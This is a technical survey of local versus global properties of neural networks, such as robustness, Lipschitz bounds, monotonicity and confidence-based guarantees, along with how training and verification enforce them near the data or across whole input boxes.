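# Local and Global Properties of Neural Networks: Constraints Near Training Points and Over the Whole Input Domain

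## What it means for a property to hold locally or globally

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function reproduces a collection of example inputs and outputs. These examples don't determine what the function does at other inputs, but people often know in advance some property it should have there. For example, a small change to a photograph should change the network's scores only a little, and an estimate of credit risk should not fall when the applicant's debt rises and nothing else changes. Engineers can require such a property locally, in small regions around the training examples, or globally, at every input the network could receive. The global requirement is much stronger when the network has many input variables.

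### Networks, properties and regions

Write the network as a function f from ℝᵐ to ℝⁿ: it takes m numbers and returns n numbers. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the outputs a score for each possible label. Many of the properties that researchers try to impose have the form

for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

The precondition P specifies which inputs the property covers, and the postcondition Q states what must be true of their outputs. A counterexample is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. Running the network on a thousand inputs checks the property only at those inputs, but the property usually covers infinitely many. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes a test, which covers one input vector, from a verification, which is a proof for every input in a stated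 region.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a common example. Its network takes five measurements (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, which range from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The highest score marks the worst advisory. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) restates one of the network's properties. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, then "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score.

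The precondition here describes a box, the region between a lower and an upper bound on each input:

H(l, u) = {x : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i}.

The unit square, for instance, is the box with l = (0, 0) and u = (1, 1). The other common region is the ε-ball around a point x̂:

B(x̂, ε) = {x : ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε}.

The ball's shape depends on how one measures distance. Under the maximum norm, which takes the largest difference in any single coordinate, the ball is a cube of side 2ε. For example, the ball around (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1 is the square running from 0.4 to 0.6 in each direction. Such a cube is a special case of a box, which can have sides of different lengths and need not be centred on a data point. Different side lengths are useful when inputs have different units, such as a distance in feet and an angle.

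The input domain D is the set of all inputs the network is meant to accept, usually a bounded box. A property is local if it applies only within stated regions around particular data points. It is global if it applies to every input in D or, for properties that compare inputs, to every pair of inputs in D. The ACAS Xu property is global because it doesn't refer to any training example and is trivially true at inputs outside its box, where its "if" clause is false.

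### Properties that compare two inputs

One can check the ACAS Xu property one input at a time. Two other properties that come up constantly do not work that way. The first is a bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over a region R. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) writes it as a supremum, in effect a maximum:

Lip(f, R) = sup ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all pairs of different points x, x′ in R.

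The Lipschitz constant of f(x) = x² is 2 over the domain [0, 1] but only 1.2 over the ball from 0.4 to 0.6, so a local measurement can underestimate how steep a function gets over its whole domain.

The second property is monotonicity. A network with a single output is monotone in input i if

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other input j.

The function x² is monotone on [0, 1] but not on [−1, 1], which is one reason to always state the domain. Monotonicity in coordinate i also compares only inputs that agree in every other coordinate. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, omit this condition from their formula for an output that never rises as coordinate i increases. Read literally, their formula requires any two inputs that agree in coordinate i to produce the same output, whatever their other coordinates,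 which is a far stronger property than monotonicity.

Computer scientists call properties that relate multiple runs of a program hyperproperties, or 2-safety properties when two runs are enough to expose a violation. A counterexample to a 2-safety property is a pair of inputs, neither of which is a violation on its own.

Robustness, the requirement that small input changes cause small output changes, shows what happens to a two-input property when it becomes local. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, define standard robustness around a data point x̂ as

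for all x, if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

Two inputs appear in the formula, but x̂ is fixed beforehand. One run of the network gives f(x̂), which from then on is a constant, and only x varies. In effect the property has become a one-input property. For the global version, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, let both inputs range over a box. For a chosen output of the network, written here simply as f, the condition is

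for all x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

This condition limits how much a score can change between nearby inputs. It does not require those inputs to share a label, because requiring that throughout the box would give every input the same label.

If the global condition holds for every output, standard robustness under the maximum norm follows around every data point in D, with the same ε and δ. The converse is false, so Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) call global robustness strictly stronger in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. They also report that the extra free variable makes verification harder to scale. Tools for proving local robustness can handle thousands of neurons, whereas earlier verifiers for the kind of global robustness they study could handle only tens.

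Fixing one of the two inputs gives up more than the formulas suggest. Casadio and colleagues also define a Lipschitz version of local robustness, again with x̂ fixed: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ for every x in the ball. It implies standard robustness with δ = εL, and the converse fails because standard robustness allows an abrupt jump right next to x̂ as long as the jump stays below δ. Even so, the Lipschitz version constrains the function only as seen from the centre of the ball. Consider

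f(x) = 100·max(0, x − 0.1) − 100·max(0, x − 0.101),

which a network with two hidden neurons can compute. The output is zero up to x = 0.1, climbs to 0.1 within the next thousandth, and stays flat from there on. Measured from x̂ = 0, the output never changes by more than the input does, so the condition holds with L = 1 in a ball of any size. Yet between 0.1 and 0.101 the slope is 100.

*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the extreme case, a function equal to x at rational numbers and 0 at irrational ones. This function also satisfies the condition at x̂ = 0 with L = 1 for every ε, but it is discontinuous everywhere except at 0. The paper notes that when both inputs range over all real vectors, the condition is equivalent to ordinary Lipschitz continuity for any ε. This is because a straight line between two distant inputs can be divided into steps shorter than ε, and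 the bounds on the steps add up. The same argument works inside a box.

In an intermediate case, both inputs can vary, each anywhere within the ε-ball around its own data point. This property is still local, although it was called global in the paper that popularized it.

### What different authors mean by "global"

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) presents a system for turning logical constraints into training losses, and distinguishes "training set constraints" from "global constraints". In a training set constraint, every variable stands for a sample from the training set, so a Lipschitz condition compares only two training images. The global version imposes the same condition on all valid images within ε of those two. Much of the earlier work had enforced constraints only at the samples themselves, so "global" was a reasonable name at the time for constraints that also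 covered the surrounding ε-balls. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) uses the same names when it describes DL2. But a network that satisfies all of DL2's global constraints can still violate the same conditions at any input more than ε away from the data.

Other authors use "global" to cover a wider set of inputs, though they differ on which set. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* quantifies over every real vector. This is the strongest reading and often stronger than necessary, because it includes impossible inputs such as images with negative pixel brightness. Boetius and Leue use a bounded box that depends on the application. For image classification, the box is the space of normalised pixel values.

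A third kind of box comes from the data. In their 2025 paper, Flinkow and colleagues say that neural network verification always assumes default lower and upper bounds, inferred from data, for any input that a property leaves unconstrained. If no drone in the training set flew faster than 10 metres per second, a proof over the inferred box does not cover a drone flying at 11. The same paper also uses "global" for any box that is not tied to a data point, including the ACAS Xu box above, which covers only part of the domain. Two results labelled "global" may therefore cover quite different sets of inputs.

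### How much of the domain the balls cover

A short calculation shows how far apart local and global can be. Take greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the standard MNIST set of handwritten digits and of Fashion-MNIST, its counterpart with pictures of clothing. Each image is a vector of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, so the domain is the unit cube in 784 dimensions, with volume 1. An ε-ball under the maximum norm with ε = 0.1 is a cube of side 0.2. It fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the domain, about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. Both datasets have 60,000 training images, and one ball around each of them fills at most about 10⁻⁵⁴³. (The true figure is lower, since balls can overlap or stick out past the edge of the domain.)

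Collecting enough data to cover the domain is infeasible, because tiling it with such cubes would take about 10⁵⁴⁸ of them. Enlarging the cubes does not help either. For 60,000 cubes to have a total volume of 1, ε would have to be about 0.49, which would let every pixel change by almost half the range from black to white and could make most images unrecognizable.

For a controller with only five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, a cube with sides of 0.2 fills 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, of the domain, and 3,125 well-placed cubes cover all of it. With enough data, a property that holds in every ball around a training point could come close to holding everywhere. So the gap between local and global properties depends heavily on the number of inputs.

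A region can fill most of the domain's volume and still contain almost none of the inputs a network will meet. Nearly all images in the 784-dimensional cube look like static, while real inputs cluster in a thin part of the domain called the data manifold. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network should never meet inputs off the manifold in normal operation, so there is no reason to require any particular behaviour there. In most cases nobody has a precise mathematical description of the manifold, so researchers usually substitute the union of small regions around the training inputs. On this view, the local property is roughly the right one, and the 10⁻⁵⁴³ figure is correct but describes a region that hardly matters.

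*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) examines how much of the set of all points within ε of the manifold lies inside the balls around the training samples. If the number of samples stays fixed while the number of input dimensions grows relative to the dimension of the manifold, this share goes to zero. This result also concerns volume, but in a region where slightly perturbed real inputs land. Boetius and Leue think a network in use is highly likely to encounter inputs that are not close to any known one.

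Much of this disagreement probably arises from differences between applications. For photographs, the case for ignoring most of the cube is strong. For an aircraft controller, a large share of the combinations of distance, angle and speed within the permitted ranges could occur, and the rare ones may be those where a mistake is dangerous.

The usual ways of scoring a network look only at the balls. Casadio and colleagues define three measures:

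- Constraint accuracy is the share of randomly sampled inputs in the tested balls that satisfy the property.
- Constraint security is the share of balls in which an attack fails to find a violation. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which looks for the worst input in a region by repeated gradient steps, returning to the region after each one.
- Verified satisfaction, which they call constraint satisfaction, is the share of balls in which a verifier proves that no violation exists.

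The first two measures can differ widely for the same network. In the 2025 experiments of Flinkow and colleagues, a network trained on MNIST without any constraint satisfied standard robustness (ε = 0.3, δ = 0.05) at 85.64% of random samples but under only 0.49% of attacks. All three measures are averages over regions around data points, so even a verified satisfaction score of 100% is a local result.

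Researchers pursue a global property in three ways. They can train the network with a loss that penalises violations. This tends to make violations rarer, but *DeepSaDe* (2023) points out that even a network with no violations on the training set is not guaranteed to satisfy the property elsewhere. They can also try to prove that a trained network has no counterexample anywhere in the domain, though the attempt may find one or run out of time. Or they can choose a form of network that satisfies the property for every setting of its weights.

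## Which properties can sensibly be required everywhere

The most obvious global version of robustness requires that nearby inputs always get the same class. Only networks that give every input the same class satisfy it, so a useful global guarantee has to be weaker. Anyone who wants such a guarantee also has to decide whether it should cover inputs that look nothing like the data.

### Why nearby inputs cannot always share a class

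Write class(x) for the label with the highest score at x. The property is

for all x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε then class(x) = class(x′).

Suppose D is a box, and the network gives label A to a point a and a different label B to a point b. The straight line from a to b stays inside the box, and we can divide it into equal steps shorter than ε. If the property held, each point along the division would have the same label as the one before it, so b would have label A. Since b has label B, at least one step must change the label, and the two ends of that step are a counterexample. The same argument works in any connected domain, meaning one that does not fall into separate pieces, although the path from a to b may have to bend.

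A smaller ε only increases the number of steps needed. Any two greyscale images in the unit cube are at most 1 apart under the maximum norm, so with ε = 0.1, eleven steps are enough to get from any image of a shirt to any image of a boot.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves the same result and illustrates it with a classifier that has a single input. Its training data are 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1 with label 1. The trained classifier switches labels at about 0.6946, and the nearest training point, 0.7, is about 0.0054 away. Checking only the training points would show the classifier to be locally robust for every ε below that distance, but it is not locally robust at the switching point for any positive ε.

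The tools in VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, prove statements about particular balls. Such a statement can be true even though a class boundary runs through other balls, so it goes too far to conclude that VNN-COMP must be wrong whenever it reports a network as robust. It would be wrong, however, to read the result as a statement about every ball.

The impossibility depends on the domain being connected. If inputs can only change in jumps larger than ε, no walk exists and the property holds trivially. Izza and Marques-Silva note that the impossibility returns once ε is at least as large as the smallest possible change. For images with 256 brightness levels, that change is about 0.004, far below commonly used values of ε.

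### Bounding the change in the output

The walk causes no contradiction if the property limits how much a score changes, as in the condition that Fukuda and colleagues verify. Each step can change a score by up to δ, so N steps can change it by up to Nδ, and the label can switch along the way.

Casadio and colleagues regard standard and Lipschitz robustness, which bound the change in the output, as desirable everywhere. They do not say the same of classification robustness, which requires every input in the ball of radius ε around a training point to get that point's label. This requirement assumes that training points lie far enough from decision boundaries that no boundary should cross the ball. The assumption is usually reasonable, since most datasets give each example a single label. When it fails, the requirement can be impossible to satisfy. If two training points with different labels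 are less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them lies in both balls and would need both labels.

Their example is a handwritten digit that a network considers 51% likely to be a 7. A small perturbation that lowers this to 49% may change the label to 9, which violates classification robustness even though the output has hardly changed. Another perturbation might raise the figure from 51% to 91% without changing the label. Classification robustness would still hold, but the jump would violate a bound on output change.

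A bound that works locally can be much too tight globally. Flinkow and colleagues tested standard robustness on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. Four steps of at most 0.3 connect any two images in the cube, so if the same condition held everywhere, no output could vary by more than 0.2. If the outputs are probabilities, no digit's probability could go from near 0 to near 1. The local version does not have this effect because the balls around well-separated images never touch, so small changes cannot add up from one image to the next. Casadio and colleagues used a looser bound, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and outputs limited to the range from −100 to 100. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, ten steps cross the cube, so even a global version would let each output vary by 100. A bound on change can therefore sensibly apply everywhere, but whoever sets it has to check that its constants let the outputs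 vary as much as the task requires.

Such a bound does not by itself guarantee a constant label. In one of their experiments with Fashion-MNIST, a verifier proved standard robustness around all 200 test images it tried, but a constant correct label around only 34% of them. If no score can change by more than δ within distance ε of an input, the label is guaranteed to stay the same throughout that ball when the winning score at the input leads by more than 2δ. This suggests modifying the class-based property to require a constant label only where the network is confident enough.

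### Abstaining, and ignoring unconfident answers

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra class, written ⊥, by which the network declines to classify an input. Writing F(x) for the network's answer, they require

for all x and x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε then F(x) = ⊥ or F(x′) = ⊥ or F(x) = F(x′).

A walk from label A to label B can now go from A to ⊥ and later from ⊥ to B, but it can't go from A to B in a single step. A band at least ε wide, in which the network abstains, must therefore separate the two classes. Their networks abstain when the winning score's lead is too small relative to a bound on how fast the scores can change.

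This requirement is less of a sacrifice than it may seem. Leino and colleagues observe that a system already meets it if it checks each input as it arrives and returns a label only when it can prove local robustness with radius ε/2. Such a system never gives different labels to two inputs at most ε apart, because the point halfway between them would need both labels.

Other definitions use the network's confidence. A classifier usually converts its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with a formula known as softmax, and conf(x) is the largest of these probabilities. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require

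for all x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ then class(x) = class(x′).

The reasoning is that a network should be unsure near a decision boundary, so the label may change there, but small perturbations should not change the label of an input that the network classifies with high confidence. Without the confidence threshold τ, only networks that give every input the same label would satisfy the property.

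The condition is asymmetric, because only x has to be confident. In their 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues argue that this can be too strict and propose a symmetric version:

for all x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ, then class(x) = class(x′).

They separate the two definitions with a very small network. It takes one number x and produces the logits (x, 0), so it chooses class 0 when x ≥ 0 and class 1 when x < 0. Its confidence is

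conf(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−|x|)),

which exceeds 0.75 exactly when |x| > ln 3, or about 1.1. Take τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5. Two confident inputs with different labels lie on opposite sides of the interval from −ln 3 to ln 3, so they are more than 2 ln 3 apart, which is about 2.2. No such pair lies within 1.5, and the symmetric property holds. The asymmetric property fails. The input 1.1 gets class 0 with confidence just over 0.75, and the input −0.4, exactly 1.5 away, gets class 1 with confidence of about 0.6. For this network the asymmetric property holds only up to ε = ln 3, half the distance that the symmetric one allows.

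The appropriate definition depends on how the system handles low-confidence answers. Athavale and colleagues describe an image that a network classifies as a dog with 95% confidence and, after a change to a few pixels, as a cat with 60% confidence. If the operator rejects every answer below 80% confidence, the cat classification is rejected and the symmetric property is enough. For a network that abstains whenever its confidence is τ or less, this property is the same as the condition with ⊥. If the system acts on every answer regardless of confidence, the operator needs the asymmetric property, which still protects only inputs that the network initially classifies with high confidence.

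### Guarantees that hold because they cover nothing

A network that always abstains satisfies the definition with ⊥, and one whose confidence never exceeds τ satisfies both confidence-based definitions. Leino and colleagues therefore also report verified-robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certificate of local robustness. An abstention counts as a failure, so a network that always abstains scores zero.

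Ordinary accuracy isn't an adequate check for the confidence-based definitions, because dividing all of a network's logits by the same large number lowers its confidence everywhere without changing any label. Suppose the domain of the network above is the interval from −5 to 5, and replace its logits by (x/5, 0). Its confidence now never exceeds 0.732, so with τ = 0.75 both properties hold for every ε, and its accuracy is unchanged. Anyone reporting such a guarantee should therefore also give the share of held-out inputs that the network classifies with confidence above τ, and its accuracy on those inputs.

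For a network that predicts credit risk from German data, the 2024 paper by Athavale and colleagues reports counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and a proof of the asymmetric property above 0.75, even for large input distances. The property could hold there because few inputs, or none, reach a confidence of 0.75.

They also prove that a network trained on law school records is robust for confidence above 0.5. Because this network has only two classes, its confidence is never below 0.5. A threshold just above 0.5 therefore excludes only inputs on which the network is almost undecided. If the inputs fill a box, as they do in the 2026 experiments, either a band of nearly undecided inputs at least ε wide separates the two labels, or the network gives every input the same label. We cannot tell which from its accuracy of 0.94, because a network that always chooses the more common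 label can score just as well on unbalanced data.

Athavale and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their 2026 paper. They looked for an input above the confidence threshold in each benchmark and found one in all of them except the ACAS Xu aircraft network. Such an input shows that the guarantee is not completely empty, but gives little indication of how many real inputs the guarantee covers.

### Inputs far from any real data

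None of these definitions distinguishes a photograph from static. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) criticize global properties in general for this. Like Cordeiro and colleagues, they would exclude inputs that a network is not expected to receive. They add that the counterexamples verifiers find for global properties are often such inputs, and so have little value.

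In a handwritten-digit example from *VeriFlow* (2024), a verifier searched for images that a classifier labels with high confidence. Without a model of the data, it returned noise that did not resemble even an oddly drawn digit. When the search used a flow model, a network trained to represent the distribution of real images, it returned atypical digits, which are more useful to someone trying to improve the classifier.

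Networks can be confident on unfamiliar inputs, as with the noise images, so the confidence-based definitions do not always exempt such inputs. Softmax confidence depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the others, not on how closely the input resembles the training data. The network with logits (x, 0) has a confidence of 0.99995 at x = 10, even if all its training data lay between −2 and 2.

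Constraining behaviour far from the data may also reduce accuracy on the data. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), which studies classifiers built from decision trees, calls global properties that ignore the data distribution sound but overly conservative. It cites experiments by Chen, Wang and colleagues in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) on a property called stability, which requires that the score change by at most a constant c however much one chosen input changes. In those experiments, only models trained to be stable passed verification. This shows that ordinary training doesn't produce stability, but it doesn't show that stability is too strict a requirement.

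Requiring global properties reduced performance modestly in those experiments. Chen and colleagues trained a detector of Twitter spam accounts to satisfy five global properties at once. Its true positive rate was 5.4% lower than that of a standard model that satisfied none of them, and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher. There is also a theoretical reason to think that the loss need not be large. Leino and colleagues prove that if a local Lipschitz bound is enough to certify a classifier's labels on some finite set of points, another classifier exists that gives the same labels there and needs only a global bound to certify them. They caution that training may not find it.

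The case for covering unfamiliar inputs is strongest in security. Chen and colleagues point out that a robustness score on test data is informative only if later inputs follow the same distribution. Malware changes over time, and an attacker may choose a sample unlike anything in the test set. One of their examples is detecting cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Only one of their features, based on the names of hash functions, is easy for an attacker to alter. They require that if the classifier rates a page malicious with at least 98% confidence, no change to that feature can make it rate the page benign. The requirement covers every page the features can describe, including pages unlike any in the test set.

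Restricting a guarantee to likely inputs also has problems. Izza and Marques-Silva object that anyone who infers a distribution from data has seen only a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, and that a distribution makes some inputs improbable but not impossible. They suggest using explicit constraints to exclude inputs that cannot occur. Xie and colleagues instead propose training a second network to recognise the relevant inputs and making its output part of the precondition. This is more flexible, but the guarantee then does not cover real inputs that the second network fails to recognise.

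Whether a property should be required everywhere depends largely on who chooses the inputs. If they come from a camera or sensor in normal use, very improbable inputs add little to the expected number of errors, and giving up accuracy to control the network's behavior on them may not be worthwhile. But an attacker searches for inputs that cause errors, so the rarity of an input in normal use offers no protection.

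### Properties that are true only near the data

Casadio and colleagues have little interest in robustness away from the data, but they see no harm in having it there. That seems right for a reasonable bound on output change. Requiring other properties everywhere can do harm, because a property that describes the world correctly near the data may not do so elsewhere.

Consider a network that predicts crop yield from the amount of fertilizer. Yield rises with the dose up to a point, after which more fertilizer damages the crop. As a simple model, let the true yield be

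y(x) = x(2 − x),

where x is the dose, scaled so that the best dose is 1. Suppose every farm in the training data used a dose between 0 and 0.8. Throughout the data, more fertilizer means more yield, and an engineer might reasonably conclude that the network should be monotone in x. Within ε-balls of radius 0.1 around the data the requirement extends to x = 0.9 at most, where it is still correct.

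If the network must be monotonically increasing over the whole domain from 0 to 2, fitting the data forces an error at x = 2. A network that fits the data predicts about 0.96 at x = 0.8, so it must predict at least that much at x = 2, where the true yield is 0. Proving that this network is monotone would therefore prove that it is wrong there. New data from overfertilized fields wouldn't solve the problem, because an increasing function can't follow a curve that falls. An unconstrained network might also be wrong at x = 2, but it could learn from the new data.

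The danger is smaller when the property expresses a decision about how the system should behave. Chen and colleagues suggest that, all else being equal, a Twitter account with more followers should never look more suspicious to a spam detector, partly because fake accounts with many followers are expensive, so the rule makes evasion cost more. That reason can still apply where spam does not fall steadily as followers increase, although the detector may then miss some spam. In the fertilizer example, the only reason for the rule was a fact about crops that stops being true at x = 1. An engineer who knows roughly where the turning point is can require the prediction to rise with dose up to that point and fall after it. One who doesn't know has grounds to require monotonicity only over the doses where the evidence supports it.

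## Training by searching for violations, near the data and across fixed boxes

Once engineers have chosen a property and the region of inputs it should cover, they can build the property into the training loss. This works with almost any network because it doesn't change the architecture. But it depends on finding inputs where the property fails, which gets harder as the region grows.

### The objective and one training step

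Ordinary training minimises a data loss L(x, y), which measures how far the network's output at x is from the desired output y. Property-driven training adds a property loss V, which is zero where the property holds and grows with the size of the violation. For a local property, Flinkow and colleagues minimise the average, over all training examples (x, y), of

λ · L(x, y) + (1 − λ) · max V(x, x′), where the maximum is over all x′ in R(x).

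R(x) is the region around x, usually an ε-ball, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that balances the two losses. Each training step first keeps the weights fixed and searches for the input x′ with the largest violation, then adjusts the weights to reduce that violation. Adversarial training, the older method for making image classifiers robust, has the same structure, but it minimises the largest data loss in each ball and has no separate property loss.

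For standard robustness on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the region consists of all images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1 and within 0.3 of the corresponding pixels in the training image x. A pixel of brightness 0.9 can therefore vary from 0.6 to 1. PGD starts at a random image x′ in this region and computes the gradient of V with respect to each pixel. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases V. If a step takes a pixel outside its permitted range, PGD resets it to the nearest permitted value. Flinkow and colleagues ran 20 such rounds from each starting point and used 30 random restarts.

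The next stage turns the worst image found into a number. DL2 translates a statement of the form a ≤ b into the loss max(0, a − b), which gives

V(x, x′) = max(0, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ − δ).

If some output differs by 0.12 between the two images, the loss is 0.07. If no output differs by more than 0.03, the loss is zero. The training program then treats x′ as fixed, combines the two losses and updates the weights by gradient descent. The next step requires a new search because the worst image for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones.

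PGD gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. If it finds no violation, the property loss is zero and the training step does nothing to enforce the property, even if a violation exists in the region. The loss above makes PGD more likely to miss violations because it is flat wherever the property holds, so a search that starts there has no gradient to follow.

### Replacing the ball with a fixed box

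For a property that doesn't refer to training examples, the region is a fixed box H(l, u), and the objective becomes

λ · (average data loss) + (1 − λ) · max V(x′), where the maximum is over all x′ in H(l, u).

With a fixed box, there is one maximum to find instead of one for each training example. The code of Flinkow and colleagues stores lower and upper bounds with every example. For a fixed box these bounds are all the same, so the searches for different examples act as extra restarts of a single search. The extra restarts are needed because the box can be far larger than any ball around a training example.

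Suppose a network with one input must keep its output at or below 0.5 everywhere between 0 and 10, and currently computes

f(x) = max(0, 1 − 10·|x − 7|).

The output is zero except for a narrow spike around x = 7, and it exceeds 0.5 only between 6.95 and 7.05. In a ball of radius 0.05 around a training point at 7, almost every starting point is already a violation. Over the whole box, the loss max(0, f(x) − 0.5) is flat outside the violating region, so a search succeeds only if it starts inside that region, which has a 1% chance of happening. With 80 restarts, the chance of finding the violation is about 55%. If the network had five inputs and the violation took up 1% of the range of each, a random start would land in it about once in ten billion attempts. Training repeats the search thousands of times, but that is too few to make up for such low odds.

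PGD also needs inputs rescaled to a common range, or step sizes proportional to the sides of the box, when input ranges differ widely. In the drone controller described below, the pitch angle varies by about 0.9 radians and the horizontal position by about 41 metres, so a step of 0.1 crosses a ninth of the first range and about a 400th of the second.

The ACAS Xu property from the first section, usually called property 2, shows how a written requirement becomes a box. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give the same three bounds, on the distance and the two speeds, and let the two angles take any value. With the inputs in the order distance, two angles, own speed, intruder speed, the corners of the box are

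l = (55,947.691, −π, −π, 1,145, lowest intruder speed)

u = (greatest distance, π, π, highest own speed, 60).

Flinkow and colleagues (2025) state the three inequalities correctly but then list 60, the upper bound on the intruder's speed, as a lower bound. A search over the resulting box would cover only intruders flying at 60 feet per second or more, so it would miss almost every case the property covers.

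One possible loss for the postcondition is the amount by which the score of "clear of conflict" exceeds the largest of the other scores, or zero if it doesn't. If "clear of conflict" scores 1,200 and the others score 900, 950, 1,000 and 1,100, this loss is 100. A differentiable logic instead derives a loss from the formula itself, which in this case is that "clear of conflict" scores below the first alternative, or below the second, and so on. DL2 multiplies the losses of statements joined by "or", because a product is zero when any factor is zero. Its loss here is 300 × 250 × 200 × 100, or 1.5 billion. Two losses that are zero at the same inputs can therefore affect training very differently.

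Flinkow and colleagues could not train on this example because the ACAS Xu data are not public. Katz and colleagues had already checked property 2 on the original system, which divides its task among 45 networks. The property applies to 36 of them, and their verifier, Reluplex, found counterexamples in 35. These violations later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Training the networks to satisfy the property would have enforced a requirement that the system did not need.

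### Penalising the average violation

Training can also penalise the average violation over a probability distribution that covers the domain. Seow (2026), in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, proposes this for a network that prices catastrophe bonds, which pay investors less if disaster losses reach a set threshold. The price should never rise when disasters become more frequent. For a differentiable function on a box, this two-input property is equivalent to a condition on single inputs: the derivative of the price f with respect to the disaster rate r must not be positive anywhere. The penalty is

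μ · E[max(0, ∂f/∂r)],

where μ sets its weight and E is the average over inputs drawn from a distribution that gives positive probability to every part of the domain.

If this average is exactly zero and the derivative is continuous, the property holds everywhere. If the derivative were positive at some input, by continuity it would also be positive throughout a small neighbourhood, which has positive probability, so the average would be positive too. Without continuity the argument can fail, because a violation at a single isolated point adds nothing to the average. Many networks are built from the ReLU function, max(0, z), and their derivatives are discontinuous. But these derivatives are constant on each of finitely many pieces, so a violation of monotonicity still fills a region with positive volume.

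Seow also proves, under some technical conditions, that as the penalty weights grow without limit, the best value of the penalised objective approaches the best value among networks with no violations. Both results concern the exact average, but training estimates it from a finite sample, and a sampled average of zero does not rule out violations at other inputs. If violations fill a millionth of the domain, measured by the sampling distribution, 10,000 samples will miss all of them 99% of the time. A million fresh samples without a violation would justify 95% confidence that violations have a total probability below about three in a million. That may be good enough if inputs in use follow the same distribution, but it offers little protection against someone searching for violations.

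Both methods would rule out violations if training could carry them out exactly, but it has to approximate them. PGD can get stuck far from the worst input, and random samples rarely land on a violation that occupies little volume. In high dimensions, sampling seems to be the weaker method, even within small balls. Casadio and colleagues report 100% constraint accuracy for standard robustness, so random sampling found no violations to correct. Yet for a network trained on data alone, a verifier could prove the same property around only 0.5% of Fashion-MNIST test images.

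### What training achieved near the data

Casadio and colleagues provided some of the first evidence on whether training a network on a property makes that property easier to prove. They trained small networks, with 30 hidden neurons, on Fashion-MNIST and on 48-by-48-pixel greyscale images from GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. For each dataset, they trained one network on the data alone and the others on the data plus one of three constraints: standard robustness, Lipschitz robustness, or strong classification robustness, which requires the true label's output to stay above a threshold, here 0.52. They then used the verifier Marabou to try to prove three properties around 200 test images with ε = 0.1. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Marabou proved each property.

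| Dataset and property to prove | Data only | Strong classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, correct label | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GTSRB, correct label | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| GTSRB, standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| GTSRB, Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

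Training on Lipschitz robustness gave more proofs of standard robustness than training on standard robustness itself. Casadio and colleagues conclude that it helps to train on a stronger property than the one to be proved. The choice of constants probably explains part of the difference. With L = 10, the Lipschitz constraint limited the output change at the edge of the ball to εL = 1, whereas the standard constraint allowed a change ten times as large, δ = 10. Training on standard robustness with δ = 1 might have removed much of the difference.

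The zeros for Lipschitz robustness may reflect the limits of the verifier as well as violations by the networks. Casadio and colleagues say that no network satisfied the property around any image, but also that verifying it was not yet feasible for tools such as Marabou. A larger Lipschitz-trained network for Fashion-MNIST, with 100 hidden neurons, withstood attacks on the property. Among the larger networks, Lipschitz training lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST only from 88.2% to 86.6% and raised it slightly on traffic signs.

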